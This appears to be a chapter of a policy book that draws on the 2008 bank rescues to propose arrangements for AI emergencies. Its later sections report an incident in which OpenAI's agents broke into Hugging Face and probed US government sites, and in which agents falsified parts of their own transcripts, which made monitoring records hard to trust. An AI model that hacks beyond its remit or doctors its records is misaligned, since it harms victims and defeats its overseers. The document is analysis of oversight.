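Four weeks later the same officials wanted the biggest banks to accept public capital. *Emergency Capital Injections Provided to Support the Viability of Bank of America* (2009), by SIGTARP, the special inspector general Congress created to oversee TARP, reconstructs how they got the banks to agree.

Paulson called the heads of nine firms on Sunday 12 October and asked them to come to Washington the next day. The firms held about three-quarters of the assets of US-owned banks. Officials, with the New York Fed in a leading role, had chosen them for their importance to the financial system.

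At 11:30 on Monday morning, the Treasury briefed the Financial Stability Oversight Board (2008) by telephone for 45 minutes. Congress had set up this board to review the Treasury's use of TARP, but Bernanke, who chaired the board, and Paulson, who was a member, were two of the plan's main designers.

The bank chiefs arrived at 3 p.m. Paulson spoke, and Geithner and others went through the terms. Each bank would get roughly 1–3% of its risk-adjusted assets, up to $25 billion. The Treasury had set aside nine offices so the executives could call their boards. One told his directors to take all the time they needed, but added that the government would still expect a signature by the end of the day. By 6:25 p.m. all nine had signed, for a total of $125 billion. They wrote the names of their banks and the amounts on the forms by hand, according to Judicial Watch, a conservative group that obtained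 the documents.

Paulson's talking points included a warning to any reluctant bank that "your regulator will require it in any circumstance." Yet he later told the Council on Foreign Relations that officials had "no ability to force banks to take capital." SIGTARP heard similarly conflicting accounts from an executive who thought he had no choice, a regulator who denied forcing anybody, and another executive who remembered colleagues calling the capital "cheap money". These accounts can be reconciled because the Treasury could not compel a bank to sell it shares, but a regulator could order a weak bank to raise capital, and few investors besides the government would have supplied it that month. Because no bank refused, it is unknown whether regulators would have carried out the threat.

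### What a small group gained and lost

The meeting took less than four hours. Banks that wanted capital later had to apply to their regulator, which might consult a council of other regulators before a Treasury committee considered the application. The committee also approved the investments in the first nine banks, but not until at least ten days after their chief executives had signed.

The small group also kept its secret. On the day of the meeting, even the Treasury secretary's chief of staff did not know which banks were coming, according to emails that Judicial Watch obtained. A leak could have started speculation about which of them was in trouble.

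Officials gave all nine banks capital together, which avoided singling out the weak ones. But they also told the public that all nine were "healthy". Paulson admitted to SIGTARP that he knew of no independent assessment of the banks, and that he had feared one of them might fail. Within months Citigroup and Bank of America each needed another $20 billion. IBJ quotes the inspector general's warning that such statements could reduce public support for the government and hamper its response to later crises. Officials could have described the nine as essential to the financial system, which was true and was why they had chosen those banks.

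Small groups can also avoid leaving records. In December 2008 Bank of America considered abandoning its purchase of Merrill Lynch, whose losses were growing. Paulson told its chief executive, Kenneth Lewis, that the Fed could remove him and his board if they backed out. Lewis asked for a written promise of more government support. Paulson gave him only a spoken one, partly because the bank would have had to disclose a letter. The Treasury was also slow to release records of the October meeting. Judicial Watch requested them three days after the meeting, and in February 2009 the Treasury replied that it had none. It released them only after Judicial Watch sued.

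Critics also thought the group was too close to the banks. Paulson had run Goldman Sachs until 2006. Stephen Friedman, who chaired the New York Fed's board, was also a Goldman director and bought Goldman shares in December 2008 while waiting for a waiver to keep both posts. Boston Review argues that the three officials, whose approach survived a change of president, treated restoring Wall Street as the goal and barely considered who would bear the cost. It adds that they then shaped the history of the crisis through their memoirs and joint books.

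The charge of shared assumptions is plausible, but much of the magazine's complaint concerns the size of the 2009 stimulus, which many other people helped to decide. A banking background does not prove bias either, since someone who had never worked in finance could hardly have designed a capital programme in four days. The payments to AIG's trading partners are a better test of bias, because in that case the officials had to choose between taxpayers and banks.

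### What the reviews found

In November 2008 the New York Fed arranged to pay banks in full for mortgage-related securities that AIG had insured. ABC News' *Watchdog* lists $16.5 billion for Société Générale, $14 billion for Goldman Sachs and smaller sums for others, about $62 billion in all. UBS had conditionally offered to accept 2% less. A year later SIGTARP reported that the New York Fed's own policy choices had left it with a negotiating strategy that was unlikely to succeed. GAO later found that the New York Fed had stopped asking for discounts before some banks replied, according to Insurance Journal's *GAO Report Raises Questions About New York Fed in 2008 AIG Bailout* (2011).

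The New York Fed answered that it had little bargaining power and wanted to treat all the banks equally. If all the banks had taken the UBS discount, taxpayers would have saved about $1.2 billion, a small amount compared with the rescue. The episode hurt the Fed mainly because the Fed appeared to have hardly tried to negotiate.

The Congressional Oversight Panel made a broader criticism in June 2010. According to *AIG bailout spared Wall Street, watchdog says* (Luhby, 2010), the panel rejected the claim that officials had to choose between letting AIG fail and rescuing all of it, and said they could have pressed private firms to share the burden. The Fed replied that no better alternative was "workable in the extreme circumstances of the time" (HuffPost, *Feds Didn't Do Enough To Avoid 'Poisonous' AIG Bailout*). Both may be right, since there was probably no time to organise a shared rescue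 by 16 September, but the panel complained that officials should have started earlier.

Officials also resisted naming the banks that AIG had paid, arguing that disclosure would do further damage. AIG published the names in March 2009 under pressure from Congress. SIGTARP later remarked that "the sky did not fall", as quoted in Truthout's *Bush Officials Knew AIG Would Use Bailout Funds to Pay Counterparties*.

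The Fed made a similar argument in court after Bloomberg News asked in 2008 for records of which banks were borrowing from it. It said that naming borrowers would stigmatise them and could cause runs. Bloomberg won in 2009 and again on appeal in 2010. In March 2011 the Supreme Court declined to hear the case, and the Fed released the records. They caused no runs, but by then the panic had been over for two years, so this does not prove the Fed was wrong to worry in 2008. Congress had meanwhile reached a sensible compromise in the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010, which requires the Fed to name those who borrow from an emergency programme, normally a year after the programme closes, and ordinary borrowers after about two years.

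The same act required future Section 13(3) programmes to be open to many firms, so the Fed could not repeat the AIG loan in the same form. It also stopped bankers on the boards of regional Reserve Banks from voting on who runs those banks, and ordered GAO to audit the Fed's crisis lending. In its 2011 report on AIG, GAO repeated its calls for better records and stricter conflict-of-interest rules.

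The courts achieved less. *Starr v. United States*, a shareholder's suit over the government's stake in AIG, never settled whether the Fed could lawfully demand the stake. The trial judge ruled against the Fed but awarded nothing, because the shares would probably have been worthless without the Fed's loan. The New York Fed's *FRBNY Amicus Brief in Federal Circuit* (2015) maintained that its lawyers and the Board's had found authority for taking the stake. The appeals court threw the case out in 2017, reasoning that any claim belonged to AIG. AIG's board had decided in 2013 not to sue. The Supreme Court refused to take the case in 2018. Such a question could easily go unanswered again, because a company that owes its survival to the government has little wish to sue it.

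### Can law restrain an emergency government?

Eric Posner and Adrian Vermeule, American law professors, think it is unrealistic to expect legislatures or courts to control a government in a crisis. In *The Executive Unbound* (2010), they argue that legislatures are too slow and know too little, so they hand the executive broad powers, and that judges defer to it until the danger has passed. They think elections and public opinion still constrain presidents, so a president who wants to be believed may accept outside monitors or appoint people from the other party.

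Congress approved the Troubled Asset Relief Program (TARP) as a plan to buy bad assets, but the Treasury used the money to buy bank shares. In December 2008 the Senate blocked a rescue of the car makers, and eight days later President George W. Bush lent them TARP money anyway.

But the theory leaves out how much officials worried about the law. The House rejected the first bill. Paulson refused to use a loophole in the July housing law, and the Fed has always maintained that it could not legally have saved Lehman. Some historians doubt the Fed's claim, but even if it was an excuse, it implies that officials expected people to care whether they had obeyed the law.

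Steven Davidoff and David Zaring argue in *Regulation by Deal* (2009) that the government behaved like an investment bank. It used contracts to get around some legal limits, justified its actions by the other side's consent, and moved on to the next deal without much regard for consistency. The law still mattered because it determined the form of each deal. The contracts that banks signed on 13 October show why consent was useful. A regulator who orders a bank to raise capital must give reasons, which the bank can challenge, but a bank that has signed a contract has little to challenge. This is convenient in an emergency but troubling afterwards, because consent means less when one side supervises the other.

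Philip Wallach's *To the Edge* (2015) distinguishes legality from legitimacy, since an action may be technically lawful and still strike the public as an abuse of power. This is roughly what happened with the AIG loan. As a remedy, Paul Tucker, a former deputy governor of the Bank of England, proposes in *Unelected Power* (2018) that elected politicians should settle beforehand what an unelected body may do in an emergency, and what happens when it reaches the limit of its powers but could still do more to contain the crisis. It might have to stop, for instance, or get a minister's approval.

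Posner and Vermeule would answer that nobody can foresee the next crisis well enough to write such rules. This is a strong objection to detailed limits on what officials may do, as TARP's change of purpose showed, but a much weaker one to rules of procedure. Congress did not need to predict a mortgage crisis to require that officials write down their reasons, keep overseers separate from the people they oversee, and publish borrowers' names after a fixed delay.

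### Who would be in the room for an AI emergency

Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, promised a specialist capability for major incidents involving AI agents in *Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026), a statement to Parliament on 12 October. It would diagnose an incident quickly, limit the damage and help the victims. The National Cyber Security Centre, the AI Security Institute and the Department for Digital, Culture, Media and Sport are working on the plans. The Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026) explains that such an incident could move faster and spread wider than the incidents governments are designed to handle.

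The statement names the bodies making the plans but not who would take the decisions, and it doesn't give anyone the power to instruct a company. The Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a UK think tank, wants the government to have strong powers to direct AI companies during an incident, according to Burges Salmon's *Preparing for AI emergencies*.

US arrangements are more scattered. A 2016 presidential directive on major cyberattacks put the FBI in charge of pursuing the attacker, the Department of Homeland Security in charge of helping the victim, and the office of the director of national intelligence in charge of intelligence support. The White House's July 2025 AI Action Plan called for government response plans to take account of AI. The Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation tests advanced models under voluntary agreements with developers. But Congress has not yet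 settled who may sign a shutdown order, and the 2016 directive's division of duties rests on the assumption that the attacker and the people who can help are on different sides. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, OpenAI was also the company best able to stop them.

OpenAI's employees made the important decisions in that case, and any government team would have depended on them. The developer holds the model's weights and the records of what its agents have done, and its engineers know how they trained and connected the system. If the model is unreleased, outsiders may not know it exists. Bank supervisors face a milder version of this problem because they have a legal right to examine banks, and banks report their assets and debts in a standard form that lets examiners compare them. AI has no equivalent of a balance sheet, and developers are often unsure why a model behaved as it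 did.

Britain has built some expertise of its own. The AI Security Institute has more than 100 technical specialists, who test some of the most powerful models before release. But ministers had to negotiate with developers and the US government to keep access to models before release. The minister, Narayan, recalled in the speech *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI* (2026) that Britain's early factory laws achieved little until the government created an inspectorate in 1833, at first with four inspectors for thousands of mills.

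A government without enough experts would probably start from the developer's own plan for containing the incident, much as the New York Fed started from the bankers' terms for AIG. The plan might well be sound, but the people who wrote it would own shares in the company and might have mistakes to hide. Engineers from a rival could check it, though they would also have a conflict of interest, as JPMorgan Chase and Goldman Sachs did in 2008. Government specialists could better judge the plan if an agreement made before the emergency let them read the developer's monitoring records directly, instead of relying on a summary over the telephone.

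## Private firms that carried out the rescues

The Fed was short of specialists in 2008, so it hired them from the industry it was rescuing. It had to secure its emergency loans, and the collateral for those that rescued Bear Stearns and AIG included complex mortgage assets and shares in AIG's subsidiaries. The regional Reserve Banks did not have enough experts to value this collateral, according to GAO's *Federal Reserve System* (2011), the audit of crisis lending that Congress ordered in the Dodd-Frank Act. From 2008 to 2010 the Reserve Banks paid outside firms $659.4 million under 103 contracts.

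About three-quarters of the money went to rescuing individual companies. The Fed used one contractor or none for programmes that resembled its ordinary lending, such as the loan auctions for banks. It relied on outside firms mainly when it took on assets it had never managed before.

### The contractors of 2008

BlackRock, an asset management company, received the largest fees. The New York Fed had set up three companies, all called Maiden Lane, to take over about $30 billion of Bear Stearns's mortgage assets and two sets of securities that were draining AIG's cash. BlackRock valued the assets, sold some of them and negotiated with other firms. By the end of 2010 it had earned $181.8 million, about a quarter of 1% of the $73 billion that the New York Fed had lent to the three companies.

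The New York Fed picked BlackRock for the AIG portfolios because BlackRock had already valued the same assets for AIG. That saved time, but it meant that the Fed's adviser had recently worked for the company the Fed was rescuing. The Reserve Banks sometimes ruled out a firm over conflicts of interest. When the Richmond Fed needed help with a planned loan to Bank of America, it did not consider BlackRock because Bank of America owned a large stake in BlackRock.

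The Fed had more time to choose managers for its purchases of government-backed mortgage bonds, which reached $1.25 trillion. It held a competition that took as little as four weeks and hired four managers with identical duties and pay. BlackRock was one of them, as the New York Fed's *Amended and Restated Investment Management Agreement* (2009) shows. The programme's contracts together cost about $65 per $1 million of bonds.

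| Contractor | Job | How the New York Fed chose it | Fees, 2008–2010 |
|---|---|---|---|
| BlackRock | Managing the Bear Stearns and AIG portfolios | Without competition for the two AIG portfolios | $181.8 million |
| Morgan Stanley | Advising on which parts of AIG to sell | Without competition | $108.4 million |
| Ernst & Young | Detailed checks on AIG's assets | Without competition | $70.9 million |
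| PIMCO, a bond manager | Running the commercial paper programme | Without competition, one day after the announcement | $33.6 million |
| Four managers and other firms | Buying and holding mortgage bonds | By competition for the managers | $81.4 million |

### What the auditors found

The Reserve Banks awarded almost two-thirds of the contracts without competition, including eight of the ten largest. The two-thirds share overstates the problem, because about a third of those contracts were worth less than $100,000 and did not require competition. But contracts awarded without competition accounted for 79% of the fees.

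New York Fed officials told GAO that a programme's success often depended on contractors starting work quickly. PIMCO, for example, began registering companies and building systems for the commercial paper programme three weeks before it signed its final contract. The contractors' fees were small compared with the emergency loans, which peaked at more than $1 trillion, and the New York Fed negotiated some of the fees down. AIG, Citigroup and Bank of America repaid $257.2 million of the fees. The Fed could not easily have borrowed staff from elsewhere in government, since the Treasury was hiring contractors for TARP too.

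This is a good defence of the first appointments but not of how long they lasted. Federal agencies generally have to limit an emergency contract to a year, but that rule does not apply to the New York Fed. Its longest and most expensive contracts ran for more than two years, and some could have run for ten. It was able to complete a competition for mortgage bond managers in four weeks, so it could have hired a firm on the first day and invited rival bids while that firm worked.

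The New York Fed was also slow to deal with conflicts of interest. An asset manager that knew what the Fed would buy next could buy it first for other clients. The contracts therefore required precautions such as separate teams, checks on email and limits on employees' own trading. But the New York Fed had no full set of rules on what the contracts should contain, and it let most contractors rely on their existing policies.

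In December 2008 the New York Fed wrote to 13 contractors, asking them to disclose conflicts of interest and explain how they would manage them. Five replied. One of them, which held assets for several programmes, said it knew of no conflict, but an affiliate began borrowing from one of those programmes that same month. The New York Fed's ethics officer found out two years later, when the Fed's board published the names of borrowers. Officials told GAO that the risk was low because the contractor's work was mostly administrative.

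The accounting firm KPMG inspected the New York Fed's most important contractors, in some cases 12 to 14 months after the contractors had started work. The New York Fed adopted a general policy on managing contractors in May 2010 and was still writing a policy on their conflicts of interest in July 2011. GAO found no case in which a conflict had undermined a programme's aims, which is reassuring, although inspections made that late are more likely to miss such a case.

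### BlackRock again in 2020

On 24 March 2020, a day after the Fed announced that it would buy corporate bonds, the New York Fed hired BlackRock to make the purchases, according to the New York Fed's *Secondary Market Corporate Credit Facility*. The programme would also buy exchange-traded funds, which hold many bonds and trade like shares. BlackRock sells such funds, so it might buy its own products with public money. Americans for Financial Reform, an advocacy group, drew attention to this conflict of interest and questioned whether BlackRock could benefit from inside information.

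The contract dealt with the most obvious part of the problem. BlackRock charged nothing for managing the funds in the Fed's portfolio and agreed to refund the fees it earned on its own funds there, according to Bloomberg's *BlackRock’s Role as Fed Adviser Confers More ‘Clout’ Than Fees* (2020). The New York Fed's *FRBNY Quarterly 13(3) Facilities Vendor Costs* (2024) shows final charges of $8.17 million, less a credit of $6.54 million for revenue from the funds, which leaves $1.63 million. BlackRock earned more, $5.74 million, from a companion programme for buying new bonds directly from companies, although the New York Fed records that the programme never bought anything.

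The refund could not cover every benefit to BlackRock. If private investors bought its funds because the Fed was buying them, BlackRock kept the fees those investors paid. The headline on Bloomberg's article points to another benefit, influence, which is harder to refund than a fee.

The Fed had clearly learned from GAO's criticisms or from the public anger behind them. The New York Fed's *Investment Management Agreement* (2020), a contract of 25 March under which BlackRock bought commercial mortgage bonds, included rules on conflicts of interest and information sharing from the start. The New York Fed published the terms two days later. Marte's *New York Fed sets fee structure and terms for agreement with BlackRock* (2020) reported an annual fee of 0.02% on the first $20 billion, 0.0125% on the next $30 billion and nothing above that, so BlackRock could earn at most $7.75 million a year.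 The corporate bond contract let the New York Fed inspect BlackRock's records, replace it or hire other managers. The New York Fed's *Vendor Information* lists the contracts for each programme and the quarterly reports on their cost.

The New York Fed began to invite competition in October 2020, and in February 2021 it gave another firm the job of managing the corporate bond programme's cash. According to the New York Fed's *SMCCF FAQ*, BlackRock stayed on to sell the bonds that year at the reserve bank's "sole direction".

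Contractors for the five emergency programmes that the New York Fed reports on cost $31.9 million in total. By then the Fed was better at writing and publishing contracts, but it still needed an outside firm within a day and had no time to compare candidates. It could have used a quiet year to choose a panel of managers by competition and agree their fees and conflict-of-interest rules.

### When the developer is also the rescuer

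The Fed could move Bear Stearns's assets into a new company and pay somebody else to manage them. Officials would find it much harder to do this with an AI system that was causing harm. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, OpenAI's monitoring raised the alert that led to the investigation, and the company stopped the tests and locked away the weights of the main model involved. OpenAI also wrote the main account of what went wrong, and outside advisers such as the security company CrowdStrike checked its understanding.

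A rival's engineers would need time to learn how OpenAI's systems fit together, and they would see its trade secrets. In an emergency that lasts hours, it is more realistic for outsiders to check what the developer is doing than to take over. The Hugging Face case shows how much outsiders can check when the company sets the terms.

#### METR's access to OpenAI

METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes how OpenAI voluntarily brought METR in. The two reached an agreement on 29 July, nine days after OpenAI had linked its agents to the break-in. Two METR researchers and one from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI's offices over three visits and interviewed nine OpenAI researchers.

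The agreement limited them to seven questions, including which models took part, how the agents reasoned and whether they hid what they did. OpenAI set the dates the inquiry covered and added the question of whether the test itself had encouraged the behaviour. METR took no payment but used about $400,000 worth of OpenAI's models for free. OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the published report, apart from a general description of the terms. METR could state at the top of the report whether the removals mattered, and it wrote that OpenAI had removed nothing important to the report's conclusions except where noted.

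At first OpenAI supplied about 285 transcripts, each recording one agent's actions and reasoning. To check whether these were complete, METR took 100 random messages between agents and looked for the agents that wrote them. Fifteen of the messages concerned the attack, and METR could trace only three of those. OpenAI repeated the check with a larger sample and concluded that the transcripts covered roughly 30% of the relevant activity. It then invited the investigators back and gave them a much larger set, in which they traced 93 of 100 messages to the exact action that produced them. Without the messages as a separate record, METR would have struggled to tell how much was missing from the transcripts.

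Even in the fuller record, agents had falsified parts of about 7% of the transcripts, apparently in small experiments that were easy to spot, and METR could not rule out subtler changes. The record was also far too long for three people to read, so they relied on an OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, to analyse it, even though copies of that model made up about 5% of the agents in the attack. METR did not catch the model lying but was not confident that it would have noticed a lie.

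The investigators could not run the main model, which OpenAI had also made unavailable to its own researchers, and they could not search the company's systems themselves. The agreement excluded OpenAI's safeguards, the earlier incidents during training, the later break-in to its own network and its response. METR could therefore explain a good deal about why agents attacked Hugging Face. But it had no remit to ask why OpenAI had restarted its hacking tests after the security incident of 5 July, which is what a government would most want to know when deciding whether to trust the company with the next emergency.

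METR also acknowledges that it depends on good relations with AI companies and did not want to discourage them from inviting investigators in future. These concerns affected some of its drafting and redaction decisions, though it stands by its conclusions. Its position is much like that of a contractor hoping for more work from a client, even if no money changes hands.

A commenter on the LessWrong copy of *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior* blamed OpenAI for the restrictive terms. The commenter wanted investigators to have the same access and editorial independence as the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates US air crashes, and suggested that the law should require this for serious incidents. That seems like the right goal. Still, OpenAI twice let the investigators return when they found gaps, which it would have had little reason to do if it wanted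 only a favourable report.

### Terms to agree beforehand

According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, METR has asked for broader access, including the ability to run every model involved, complete transcripts, interviews with staff and searches of the training data. Much of this would take too long to help during an emergency, but the article adds that a narrower first inquiry could establish basic facts sooner. Before anything went wrong, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI had each let METR examine their most capable internal models, including the models' raw reasoning, for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026).

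A government could build on such agreements by choosing the investigators itself and billing the company. AIG repaid the New York Fed for advisers the New York Fed had picked, so they did not owe their jobs to AIG. Investigators should declare their conflicts of interest before joining the government's list, because the New York Fed got few answers when it asked contractors about theirs after work had begun. The list could also include engineers from rival developers, if they agreed to work in separate teams and not to use what they learned. Each emergency appointment could lapse after a month or two unless the government renewed it or held a competition.

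The agreement should also settle who controls the evidence. If a developer continuously copied its monitoring records to an outside custodian, nobody at the company could later delete them or hand over only some of them. Copying would not help with entries that an agent had falsified from the start, so investigators would still need a second record to compare them with, as METR did. They would also need a model from another developer to help them read the records. The company would have a fair claim to keep trade secrets out of the public report, but the government could receive the full version, and someone other than the company could decide what to remove.

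The developer's own engineers would probably still have to stop the model. The agreement could name them and let an outside specialist watch them work and confirm to the government that the model had stopped.

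## Countries acting together in October 2008

A government can make such agreements only with developers it has power over, but an emergency may start abroad. In early October 2008, European governments made the panic worse for one another by protecting their own banks separately. By the middle of the month, they and the United States had adopted much the same plan.

### How one guarantee led to others

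Ireland's guarantee of its banks at the end of September gave savers elsewhere a reason to move their money. Deposits were reportedly leaving British banks for the British branches of Irish ones, according to InvestSMART's *A crisis of confidence*. Britain raised its deposit insurance limit from £35,000 to £50,000, and Greece promised to protect its citizens' deposits without limit.

On 4 October 2008, France, Germany, Italy and Britain, the European members of the G8, promised to consider the "cross-border effects of national decisions." The next day Germany said it would guarantee all private deposits in its banks. In KUNC's *How Ireland's Bank Bailout Shook the World* (2010), the economist Sebastian Dullien says money had been moving from Germany and France to Ireland because depositors thought it would be safe there. French president Nicolas Sarkozy had proposed a common European rescue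 fund of €300 billion, but *Greece guarantees deposits* reported that the chances of a joint response were fading as countries acted alone.

Engineer, Schure and Gillis (2013), in *A positive analysis of deposit insurance provision*, model deposit guarantees as a game in which countries compete for deposits to protect their banks from capital flight. In a simple example with two countries, a guarantee costs a government $2 billion in expected losses. If only one country offers a guarantee, it attracts deposits worth $5 billion to it, and the other country loses $10 billion from their departure. A country whose neighbour has no guarantee therefore gains $3 billion by offering one. If the neighbour has one, the country loses $2 billion by matching it but $10 billion by not matching it. Both countries therefore offer guarantees, and each ends up $2 billion worse off than if neither had.

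That result is too pessimistic for October 2008, when banks were in danger with or without Ireland's guarantee. If the panic would cost each country another $15 billion unless both offered guarantees, then both do best by offering them, and they have reason to do so even without an agreement. But if they act separately, the country that moves last loses deposits while it waits, and each new guarantee has to be at least as generous as the one before.

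*The Travels of a bank deposit in turbulent times* (Qi, Kleimeier and Sander) finds that governments' emergency actions in 2008–09 shifted large amounts of deposits across borders. An earlier version, *Deposit Insurance in Times of Crises* (Kleimeier-Ros, Qi and Sander, 2016), concludes that depositors mainly wanted safety and that more uniform insurance could have steadied them.

Putting capital into banks creates a different problem, because when a bank operates in several countries, each government would like the others' taxpayers to pay. Some banks were also too big for their home country to rescue. Barry Eichengreen, an economic historian, pointed out in VoxEU's *The content of coordination* that UBS and Credit Suisse each had assets of several times Switzerland's annual output.

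### Seven days in October

#### Wednesday 8 October: interest rates and the British plan

Lanman (2008) reports that on 4 October Bernanke began discussing a joint rate cut with Mervyn King of the Bank of England and Jean-Claude Trichet of the European Central Bank. After several days of conversations, the heads of the Japanese and Canadian central banks joined them on a call to edit a statement the Fed had drafted.

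The Federal Reserve released the joint statement at 7 a.m. in Washington, which was noon in London. The central banks of Canada, Britain, the euro area, the United States, Sweden and Switzerland all cut rates, the Fed by half a percentage point to 1.5%. The Bank of Japan did not cut but expressed its "strong support". China did not sign the statement but cut its own rates by 0.27 percentage points later that day, according to ThinkAdvisor's *Seven Major Central Banks Cut Interest Rates* (2008). *The biggest bet in the world* (Stewart, Elliott and colleagues, 2008) reports that Mervyn King, governor of the Bank of England, told the British prime minister, Gordon Brown, about the decision 19 minutes before the announcement. The central banks could move quickly because they did not need their governments' permission.

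Brown's government had announced its own plan that morning. It offered eight large lenders up to £50 billion of capital and guaranteed about £250 billion of new bank debt. The Bank of England would make at least £200 billion available through one of its lending schemes. HM Treasury's *Financial support to the banking industry* (2008) says that banks could use the guaranteed debt as collateral for central bank loans, so the guarantee also helped them borrow from the Bank of England.

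#### Friday 10 October: the G7

Neither measure stopped the panic. By Friday, banks were charging one another more than four percentage points above what the US government paid to borrow for three months, up from about a quarter of a point before the crisis. Finance ministers and central bankers from the G7 (the United States, Japan, Germany, France, Britain, Italy and Canada) met at the US Treasury that afternoon.

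Coyne writes in *Inside the meeting that saved the world* that the meeting nearly failed. Europeans blamed the Americans for saving Bear Stearns and AIG but not Lehman, and blamed the British for acting alone two days earlier. The German minister, Peer Steinbrück, spoke angrily for ten minutes. Ministers at such meetings usually read out prepared speeches and approve a text officials have already written. This time they threw the text away and wrote a short one, as Conway describes in *The G7 and the "spirit of 2008"*.

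The G7 (2008) agreed on five points:

1. Use all available tools to support financial institutions important to the whole system and prevent their failure.
2. Unfreeze credit markets and make sure banks can borrow.
3. Make sure banks can raise enough capital, from governments if necessary.
4. Keep deposit insurance strong and consistent between countries.
5. Restart trading in mortgages and similar assets where appropriate.

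The statement also said governments should avoid harming other countries. The next day, the IMF's *World Finance Chiefs Back Action Plan to Combat Crisis* (2008) reported that the fund's much larger membership had endorsed the plan.

#### Sunday 12 October to Tuesday 14 October: Paris and Washington

On Sunday the leaders of the euro countries met in Paris. According to the French research institute OFCE, they invited Brown to present his plan although Britain did not use the euro. In their declaration, reproduced in Grahnlaw's *EMU* (2008), they followed the British plan closely but let each country choose its own amounts. They also said guarantees should be open to large subsidiaries of foreign banks, and warned that big differences between national schemes could do harm. The German chancellor, Angela Merkel, called the declaration a "tool box", and DW's *Giving Credit* (2008) reported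 that France, Germany and Italy would give details of their own plans the next day.

On Monday the Fed removed the limit on its dollar lending to several foreign central banks through existing swap lines. On Tuesday the US authorities announced their package, after nine large banks had agreed to take part. The Federal Reserve (2008) presented the package as part of the strategy the G7 had agreed.

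| | Britain, 8 October | Euro area, 12 October | United States, 14 October |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capital | Up to £50 billion | Each country decides | Up to $250 billion |
| Guarantee of new bank debt | About £250 billion | Debt of up to five years; schemes run until the end of 2009 | Senior debt of insured banks and their holding companies |
| Central bank lending | At least £200 billion through one scheme | The European Central Bank eases its terms | The Fed will buy companies' commercial paper from 27 October |

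Some stock markets had their largest gains ever on the Monday, but the US plan still hadn't convinced investors by Wednesday, according to ThinkAdvisor's *U.S. Plan to Invest in Banks Fails to Convince Investors Yet* (2008). Mark Carney, then governor of the Bank of Canada, later called the G7 meeting "the beginning of the end" of the crisis. So many measures arrived within a week that nobody can say how much each contributed.

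### Why others copied Britain

Brown said in a newspaper article, quoted in Calculated Risk's *Gordon Brown* (2008), that his plan was the first to deal with banks' cash, funding and capital together. The economist Paul Krugman wrote in *Gordon does good* that Britain had defined the worldwide rescue while other rich countries caught up. Krugman gives Britain slightly too much credit, since US officials had listed buying bank shares as an option in April 2008. But Britain had published a complete plan with figures, which other governments could adapt over a weekend.

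Quaglia, in *The 'British plan' as a pace-setter*, agrees that the plan was not especially original. She argues that it could spread across Europe because each country would rescue its own banks and the European Union would need to do little. Sarkozy's fund, by contrast, would have required governments to agree on who paid into it and whose banks it saved.

The G7's statement was also quicker to produce than a treaty, which governments would have had to negotiate and then, in many countries, put to their parliaments. Eichengreen had warned before the meeting that "empty words of reassurance" could make the panic worse, and the statement's five points contained no amounts or dates. RealClearMarkets' *Reaction to the G7 Communique* (2008) argued that the meeting should ideally have produced a guarantee of all lending between banks for at least a year. But Lehman's collapse had raised doubts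 about whether governments would rescue other important institutions. The G7 promised to prevent such institutions from failing, and governments began to carry out that promise within days.

The G7 governments also had a strong reason to keep their word. Eichengreen pointed out that once Britain had strengthened its banks, money would flow to them from countries that had not done the same. Competition between countries had earlier spread guarantees in a disorderly way, but now it hurt any government that lagged behind, so the G7 didn't need a court or an inspector to enforce its statement. The agreement mostly helped governments act at the same time and on similar terms.

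### What made agreement possible

The officials involved already knew one another, which helped them agree quickly once they wanted to. G7 officials one level below the ministers held a conference call every morning, and sometimes a second in the evening. The meeting of 10 October was a regular autumn meeting that happened to fall in the week it was needed. But familiarity did not make governments want to agree. Germany's finance minister also knew his colleagues well, and Germany still guaranteed its deposits a day after promising to consider its neighbours.

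The risk of shared losses helped bring countries together in October 2008. Banks had lent to one another across borders, so a failure in one country would have cost creditors in others. Banks around the world also badly needed dollars, which only the Fed could create. The United States could lend other countries those dollars at little risk because their central banks, rather than their commercial banks, owed it the money.

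These conditions only partly hold for AI. Several countries have government institutes that test AI models, and these institutes already work together. An escaped AI system could harm any country, but if most of the damage fell on one, the others would have less reason to help. The United States has many of the leading AI companies, but China has strong models of its own and does not depend on American ones the way foreign banks depended on dollars.

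The loss of an AI service could set off the same competition between governments as Ireland's guarantee did. If a large provider failed, a government might reserve the remaining computing capacity on its territory for its own hospitals. Foreign hospitals would lose access, giving their governments reason to reserve capacity too. The US export controls on Anthropic's models in June 2026 targeted foreigners. Governments could agree beforehand to treat essential users abroad like those at home, much as the Paris declaration opened guarantees to foreign banks' subsidiaries.

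### What countries have agreed about AI

*OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (Condon, 2026) reports that in September 2026 President Donald Trump and China's president, Xi Jinping, agreed to share information on AI dangers and coordinate efforts to keep AI safe. Sharing information could help in an emergency like the Hugging Face break-in, when the victim did not know whose agents were attacking it. But governments may hesitate to share the most useful warnings, because a rival that learns an AI system has escaped also learns what the system can do and where its owner's security is weak. Trump also told reporters that the United States would not be "putting on brakes" because it was far ahead of China.

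France and Canada were among six countries that signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security on 9 November 2026, along with ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft. The signatories promised to share alerts about serious incidents and to allow outside testing "where appropriate". The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026) reports that the text sets no deadlines or common limits on risk, and that the United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign. The United States and China have the two most advanced AI industries. The G7's 2008 statement was also vague, but the United States signed it and had $700 billion to spend, which Congress had approved a week earlier.

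#### Arrangements made beforehand

*Breaking the deadlock on AI governance* (Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues, 2026), a paper for the London policy institute Chatham House, argues that only a crisis may bring governments to agree on AI, and that they should prepare for one now. It notes that crises usually activate existing arrangements instead of producing new ones. The G7's response in October 2008 fits that pattern.

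Chatham House mainly proposes that countries draft agreements in advance, with the central obligations settled and optional parts to suit different emergencies. The countries would also agree on "red lines" that, if crossed, would trigger steps such as reporting a threat. As a precedent, Chatham House cites a plan to reduce the use of certain refrigerant gases, which existed in draft years before countries adopted it in 2016. A draft can speed up a treaty, as in that case, but even a fast treaty takes far longer than the hours available in an emergency.

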